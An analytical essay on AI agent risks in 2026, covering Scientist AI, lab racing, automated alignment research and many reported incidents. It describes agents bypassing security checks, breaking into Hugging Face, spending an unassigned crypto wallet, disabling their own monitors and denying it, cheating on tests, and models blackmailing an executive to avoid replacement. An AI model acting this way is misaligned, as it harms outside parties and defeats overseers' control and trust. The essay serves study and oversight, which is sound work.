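Bengio and colleagues call their alternative "Scientist AI". It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One part, the world model, would generate theories $T$ to explain the data $D$ and weight them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely. It also gets more if it is short, because the prior $P(T)$ falls exponentially with the theory's length. The other part, the inference machine, would estimate how probable an answer $Y$ is, given a question $X$, by averaging over all the theories:

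$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. In the first, the folder is an old backup, and the chance of harm is 2%. In the second, it holds the only copy of the customer records, and the chance is 90%. The average is 46%, so a safeguard that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would stop the deletion. A system that had settled on the first theory would allow it.

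Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. Training would adjust its estimates to fit a fixed dataset, with no reward for changing anything in the world. The system would keep no memory between questions. People could also ask it to make a forecast as if nobody would ever read the answer, so that an election prediction, for instance, would not account for its own effect on voters.

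The design is still largely a research plan. There are far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers had tried the methods for this only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network. Their more modest short-term plan is to adapt an existing model into a guardrail, which estimates whether an agent's proposed action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so someone would have to keep building stronger guardrails. In this role, Scientist AI would work alongside agents rather than replace them.

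### A question-answering system in a loop

A little software can turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts. A program could ask Scientist AI, "What command would a skilled engineer run next to fix this bug?", run the most probable answer, add the output to the next question and ask again. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. The question supplies a goal, the tools supply the affordances, and the growing text supplies the memory that Scientist AI was designed to lack. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. They also warn that asking for action plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, even though nobody trained the system with rewards.

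The distinction therefore holds for the model but not for the system around it. It still has some value for the system, because a person can read the goal in the question, and the actions stop when the program stops querying the model. An agent trained to pursue a goal might have learned a different one that nobody can see. But calling a system non-agentic is partly an assumption about how people will use it. If a criminal writes the question, or an honest user writes it carelessly, the looped system can do the same damage as any other agent.

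Somebody would have to enforce that promise. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could screen questions and answers. They also call for security measures, laws and international treaties, since technical solutions alone would not be enough. A company that hosts the model could refuse dangerous requests, but most requests in a loop look innocent. "Which command lists the files in this folder?" could come from a student or from an agent breaking into a computer. The host would need to see the whole session to tell them apart, which Anthropic already can't do reliably for agents that other companies build. The host would also have a financial reason not to monitor sessions closely, because its customers would be paying for agents. If the trained model leaked, the host could not stop anyone from writing the loop.

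Mitchell and colleagues' proposal has a similar weakness, since experienced users of Claude Code often switch off its requests for approval. Both proposals depend on people giving up some convenience or revenue, and many won't unless someone makes them.

### What defenders of agents reply

One serious objection to replacing agents with Scientist AI is that useful work requires action. A system that only estimates probabilities is of little use to a customer who wants a bug fixed or a trip booked. The objection is weaker in science, where Bengio and colleagues argue that good predictions are enough to design experiments, which people can then carry out. It hardly applies to the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who accept agents that take many steps under some human control.

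Defenders also say that gradual release reveals risks while they are still small. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. This supports the claim that tests miss some risks, but it also shows that people outside the company may be harmed before those risks are discovered.

Companies' main reply is that if one developer abstains, others will go ahead. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off holding back. Bengio and colleagues largely agree with this description and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem.

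Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the stakes. Suppose racing is worth $10 billion to a lab and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the lab $500 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. The lab's expected loss is $5 billion, less than its gain, so it races, although the expected loss to the whole world is $55 billion. If the accident would cost the lab $2 trillion, its expected loss would be $20 billion, and it should hold back even if its rivals don't. The reply can explain why a lab keeps racing, but it doesn't show that the world is better off, and it gives governments a reason to step in.

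### Can agents speed up safety research?

Another reply is that agents could help solve the problems they create. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models that already help build their successors could speed up alignment research as much. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

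The study targeted ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour into the small one.

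The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and that mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

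For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, also had up to eight hours to suggest methods, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap and the humans' closed 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150.

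The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. More interestingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

The methods also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, and an agent that follows instructions less well is not obviously safer. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

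Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the reviewing model. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether gains like these would last through further reinforcement learning.

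The study supports the reply for failures that someone has already noticed and can measure. Bengio and colleagues worry most about an agent that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, and such an agent would do well on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did poor work on open-ended questions. Agents also speed up the work that makes AI more capable. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, safety research could fall further behind capability research even if agents make it much faster.

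### How far company leaders have moved

Company leaders now accept part of the critics' case. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures that day, including that of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter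 Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In his September essay, Amodei went further, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and describes his three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with the rest of the world, while keeping advanced chips from China so that it could not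 overtake them.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other steps need cooperation that nobody has secured. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

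*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build AI. Amodei also uses this argument to justify taking part in AI development, since a careful company that stays out has no say in how others build it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's "race to the top", its attempt to make companies compete on safety, also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

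Amodei's plan would slow AI progress without halting it. That gives Bengio and colleagues some of the time their alternative would need, but it does not redirect research away from agents. It also does not set the limit that Mitchell and colleagues want, because a company could take two extra years and still build a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI was still pursuing its automated AI researcher in the same month that Altman backed pacing.

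## The risks companies report from their own agents

AI companies reported many incidents with their own agents in 2026 besides the break-in at Hugging Face, which helped to change Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. Shavit and colleagues sort such harms into failures, vulnerabilities, and abuse. An agent fails when it does not reach its objective, or reaches it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker take over or undermine the agent. Abuse is the use of an agent for harmful purposes.

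### Where misalignment fits

This scheme has no separate class for misalignment, a system's pursuit of ends that its developer or user did not intend. Most misalignment falls under failure, along with plain mistakes, although the two need different remedies. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might misread a date and delete the wrong files, and a more capable model would probably do better. But if the agent finds the folder locked and breaks the lock against its instructions, greater capability might only make it better at breaking locks.

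This class of risk also overlaps with the others. Some of OpenAI's agents broke rules in July 2026 because other agents told them to. No attacker was involved, but one could exploit the same willingness to follow instructions from unknown sources. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

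The strongest evidence about these risks comes from agents' effects on real systems, followed by their behaviour in simulations and then by predictions. Many of the 2026 incidents began in tests or training, but they belong with the strongest evidence because the agents reached real computers and data.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had so far allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company.

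In one case the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its method on GitHub. The conflicting instructions might explain why it chose GitHub, but they don't excuse bypassing the restrictions.

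In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and described this openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's existing tests missed this behaviour because they suited models that worked for shorter periods and stopped when something blocked them. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an unacceptable result.

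OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Users also got a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by re-running a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no counts, and the model may not have repeated its earlier actions. OpenAI had also used lessons from failures like these to build the safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

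Some of the severity judgements are debatable, too. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the outcome was mild only because the command happened to time out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. thezvi praised the pause and the detailed account, but objected that better memory and monitoring make incidents rarer without fixing the underlying problem, which is that the model gets around restrictions whenever doing so helps it finish a task. OpenAI did train against this tendency, but it has published too little to show how well the training worked.

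### The Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do, and it did not apply all the protections its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release, though agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

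During training in May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving one another messages and also reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its importance. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

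On 9 July, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company. From 11 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. By 19 July, they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, KQED reported. It told the police about the attack without knowing who was responsible, then disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company connected its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

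The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to have AI agents do much of the reading, though they say these agents were often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier events in training or check OpenAI's report.

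Impossible tasks were a major factor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive a little differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

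Hugging Face's staff saw no malice in any of this. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is not very reassuring, since the agents still collected passwords and administrator rights because these seemed useful for passing a test. Bengio and colleagues predict roughly this behavior when they argue that gaining resources helps with almost any goal.

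One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on, while others refused to take part, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack either. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. According to CyberScoop's report on the technical findings, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

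OpenAI argues that its usual protections would have made a large difference. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran in ChatGPT's production set-up. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the company itself, which had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring of exactly this behaviour. They also raise the question of why OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability with those monitors off.

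Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI isolated the main model's trained parameters and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

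### Other incidents outside the companies

Anthropic disclosed three breaches of outside organisations in July and a fourth incident in September. All four happened during security tests in which Anthropic had mistakenly connected models to the internet, according to Hindustan Times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

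These cases are harder to classify than OpenAI's. An agent that attacks a real business because the business resembles the fictional one may have misunderstood its situation, and Anthropic's staff made the mistake that let the agent out. OpenAI's agents got past existing barriers, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI did not always disclose incidents first. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI found or disclosed most of them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

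OpenAI rated two of the four October additions as critical. In one, an internal model got past a block on a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct despite the intrusion. In the other, a model looking up public data entered internal systems and changed them.

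OpenAI did not name the government website. California separately alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that emerged after the Hugging Face incident. The hospital data also dates from June, but public accounts do not establish that it came from Australia.

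In another case reported in October, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment during a test on 26 June. In its reasoning, the model treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Some incidents stayed inside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in early October two OpenAI agents on internal coding jobs weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one of them later denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

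METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. People may report more incidents when the subject is in the news, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that more incidents occurred. The count also doesn't measure how often agents go wrong per task.

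### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which under California law must affect a community or a considerable number of people. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

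In its own reports, OpenAI has already conceded several facts that California relies on in its lawsuit: its agents escaped, its monitors were not running on the tests concerned, and some of its staff had seen warning signs in May. These facts do not establish that the company knowingly endangered or deceived anyone. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

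Bonta also calls the breach one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents are confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is about four times the number listed on OpenAI's public page in October, although the two counts may use different criteria.

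The state wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the order and the profits are likely to matter more than these payments.

### Behaviour in simulated tests

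Before these incidents, much of the evidence about misaligned agents came from simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known example, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model that could read and send company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

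Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. The scenarios left the model few ways to protect its position and placed the compromising information where it was sure to find it. Critics could reasonably argue that a model might recognise the plot as contrived and continue it as fiction. Against this, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. But a model's statements are imperfect evidence of what produced its behaviour. The scenario was also designed to provoke blackmail, so little can be inferred from the high rates about how often it would happen in an office.

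In another 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own. It found none of them "egregiously misaligned", but all showed some concerning behaviour in simulations. As far as the companies have reported, agents in the real incidents of 2026 mostly broke rules to complete tasks or get better scores, rather than to avoid replacement, as in the blackmail scenario.

Newer models do better on some measures. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model's system card, OpenAI warns that models can sometimes tell they are being tested, which limits what such results show. One of the two agents that weakened their monitoring in October was built on Astra.

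In August, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These totals cannot show which model is more prone to social engineering without the number of attempts each one made.

### Risks that companies predict

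Some risks that companies describe have not happened yet, or have happened only on a small scale. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues warned of races to adopt agents, job losses, changes in the balance between attack and defence, and correlated failures, in which many agents go wrong together. Correlated failures became less hypothetical when hundreds of agents built on the same model joined the Hugging Face attack. Some copies refused, however, so agents built on the same model do not always behave alike.

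Amodei's prediction is much more severe. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no estimate of how likely this is. The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can combine several security flaws, but a persistent botnet would also have to survive while thousands of organisations tried to remove it.

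Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is a personal judgement that no incident so far can confirm or refute. Such predictions can also lead people to mistake ordinary accidents for evidence of dangerous AI. When several American companies and the aviation authority had outages in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

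### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that companies should release agents in limited stages and use what they learn at each stage to improve their tests and safeguards. This approach is called iterative deployment.

1. No set of tests can foresee everything an agent will do in real use.
2. Limited, monitored use reveals failures that the tests missed.
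3. The harm during limited use stays small enough to correct.

Most people would accept that tests are incomplete. Sheahan (2026) makes this point for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise says in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only over time, and the long-running model is a clear example.

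Limited use is less certain to reveal the remaining failures. It did so with the long-running model because people were watching and could stop the model. In other cases, OpenAI had the evidence for months before it found the problem, or one team saw a warning that others did not understand. Limited use produces information about failures, but someone still has to find that information and act on it.

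The Hugging Face breach happened before any release, which exposes another gap in the argument that testing is safe and that a system first encounters the outside world at deployment. An agent that can leave its testing environment can reach outside systems during the test, so a company needs monitoring and containment in place by then. OpenAI in effect admitted this when it extended monitoring to training and tests.

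The incidents that reached outsiders are the best evidence of whether harm stays small enough to correct. The last column below is a judgement based on the published facts.

| Incident | Known effect on outsiders | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model published its training method | Other contestants used the method before OpenAI withdrew it | No, but it did no obvious harm |
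| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | They obtained private data and credentials | Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but not undo the exposure of the data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real business's systems | It downloaded user data and deleted records | Backups could restore the records, but not undo the download |
| Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package | Real systems installed it | Owners could remove it once they knew |
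| A model downloaded hospital bed data | OpenAI held data it had no permission to take | OpenAI could delete its copies |
| A model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet | Someone else's funds paid for its task | OpenAI could repay the owner, if it could find them |

The known harms are fairly small, which supports the argument for staged release up to a point, but some of them can't be undone. Nobody can make exposed data private again, and six later record entries in the training contest cite the method that OpenAI's model should never have posted. The damage also stayed small partly for reasons unrelated to staged release. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, and the agents were looking for clues to a test score. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more harm in the days before OpenAI noticed.

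Defenders of staged release can reply that the alternatives are worse. If no test is complete, a company that waits for a complete one will never release anything, and a company that skips the limited stages will discover the same failures when millions of people are using its agents. They can also argue that it is better to learn from agents that steal clues than from later ones that could disable a hospital. OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach, and a company that had seen no incident might not have been willing to do so.

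This reply is a reason to prefer small stages to large ones, but not evidence that the next stage is small enough. The damage an agent can do before anyone stops it depends on how fast it works and how long it goes unnoticed. Agents are getting faster and more capable, and OpenAI took more than two months to notice the wallet payment. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. To do that, it would have to know before each stage that people could repair the worst likely failure, and it would have to rely partly on the tests it admits are incomplete.

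## The technical problems companies say are unsolved

A company that releases agents in stages still has to decide what to test, what to forbid and when a person must step in. In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices to guide these decisions and listed open questions under each. They said the practices would not fully contain the risks of even the systems of that time. They also did not cover attackers who hijack agents, a problem they expected to need its own practices.

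| Practice | What it involves | A question left open in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for the task | The deployer or user tests whether the agent is reliable in conditions close to real use | How much testing is enough, and which failures will no test reveal in advance? |
| Limits and approval | The deployer rules out some actions and requires a person's consent for others | How can people review requests without becoming a rubber stamp? |
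| Default behaviour | The developer builds in cautious assumptions, for example that users don't want the agent to spend their money | What should an agent do when two defaults conflict? |
| Legibility | The user can see the agent's actions and reasoning | How can developers get accounts of the reasoning that match what actually produced the action? |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system checks what the agent does | How can anyone verify a monitor when the agent is more capable than it is? |
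| Attributability | Outsiders can trace an agent to the person responsible for it | How would identity checks for agents work in practice? |
| Interruptibility | People can stop an agent at any time without leaving a mess | What should take over when an agent stops halfway? |

To assess suitability, Shavit and colleagues suggested testing an agent's subtasks separately. One early customer building an agent to troubleshoot cloud computing ran separate tests of how well it gathered information, calculated and reasoned. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent might pass every such test and still fail to chain the steps together. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in how agents respond to harmful requests. They gave models 375 harmful tasks in a simulated environment. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 91% of the tasks when the researchers supplied the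 right tool for each step, but only 78% when it had to choose its own tools, as it would in real use. A deployer who ran only the simpler test would have overestimated how safe the agent was.

Having agents ask about unclear requests has worked better. In a study of how people use its agents, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. So developers can train agents to ask more when a task is harder, although Anthropic admits that the questions may come at the wrong moments. Conflicting defaults still have no good solution. An agent that learns both to finish what it starts and to respect restrictions can't do both when a restriction blocks the task, and in that situation OpenAI's long-running model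 broke the restriction.

Legibility has been useful mainly after the fact. The written reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face helped investigators work out why the agents had done it. But Shavit and colleagues had warned that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write down, so a harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. They also expected the text to grow beyond what a user could follow, and the investigators of that breach needed AI agents to read most of it. A plain list of the agent's actions is shorter and slows the agent less than approvals do, but it suits only actions that people can reverse after seeing them.

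There has been little progress on attributability. Shavit and colleagues imagined giving each agent an identifier, like a business registration, which a bank or another company could demand before a high-stakes transaction. People could stay anonymous elsewhere, to limit surveillance. This might work for an agent that wants to open an account, but an agent breaking into a system wouldn't identify itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, it took days to establish whose agents were responsible.

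Simple interruption is easy to provide, and Claude Code's users interrupt it routinely, but it is harder to ensure that an interrupted agent leaves its work in good order. In Shavit and colleagues' example, a user stops an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. The agent could already have prepared a script to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. But such a fallback is harder to prepare for longer and more varied tasks, and carrying it out might require another agent. The user also needs to be able to stop any other agents that the first one has started. If the user can't or won't act, the deployer or the data centre could cut the agent off, but only if they know roughly what they are running, which raises privacy concerns.

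### Rare failures over long runs

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. If the task has 100 steps, the steps fail independently of one another, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing the whole task is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. To complete a 100-step task without a mistake nine times out of ten, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

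If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. However, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each step independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action in 100 steps. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so a coding agent might take none in a day while a customer-service agent takes dozens.

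A deployer may be able to live with failed tasks but not with, say, a deleted customer database. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that such a disaster happens in no more than 1 run in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no disaster in $n$ runs would be $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$. The deployer needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

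The deployer would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a disaster. At eight hours each, these would take 240,000 agent-hours, or ten days with 1,000 agents running continuously. If one disaster happened during the test, the deployer would need about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same confidence. Strictly speaking, the deployer would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

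Large companies can run tests on this scale, at least in simulation, as OpenAI showed when it simulated 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. It is harder to find out whether each run contained a disaster. A person who spent ten minutes on each run would need 5,000 hours to review 30,000 of them, and ten minutes is not long to judge eight hours of work. An automatic judge would be faster, but if it missed half of the disasters, the deployer would need twice as many runs. Even after a successful test, the disaster rate could be just under 1 in 10,000, which would mean almost 100 disasters a day for a company whose customers start a million runs a day.

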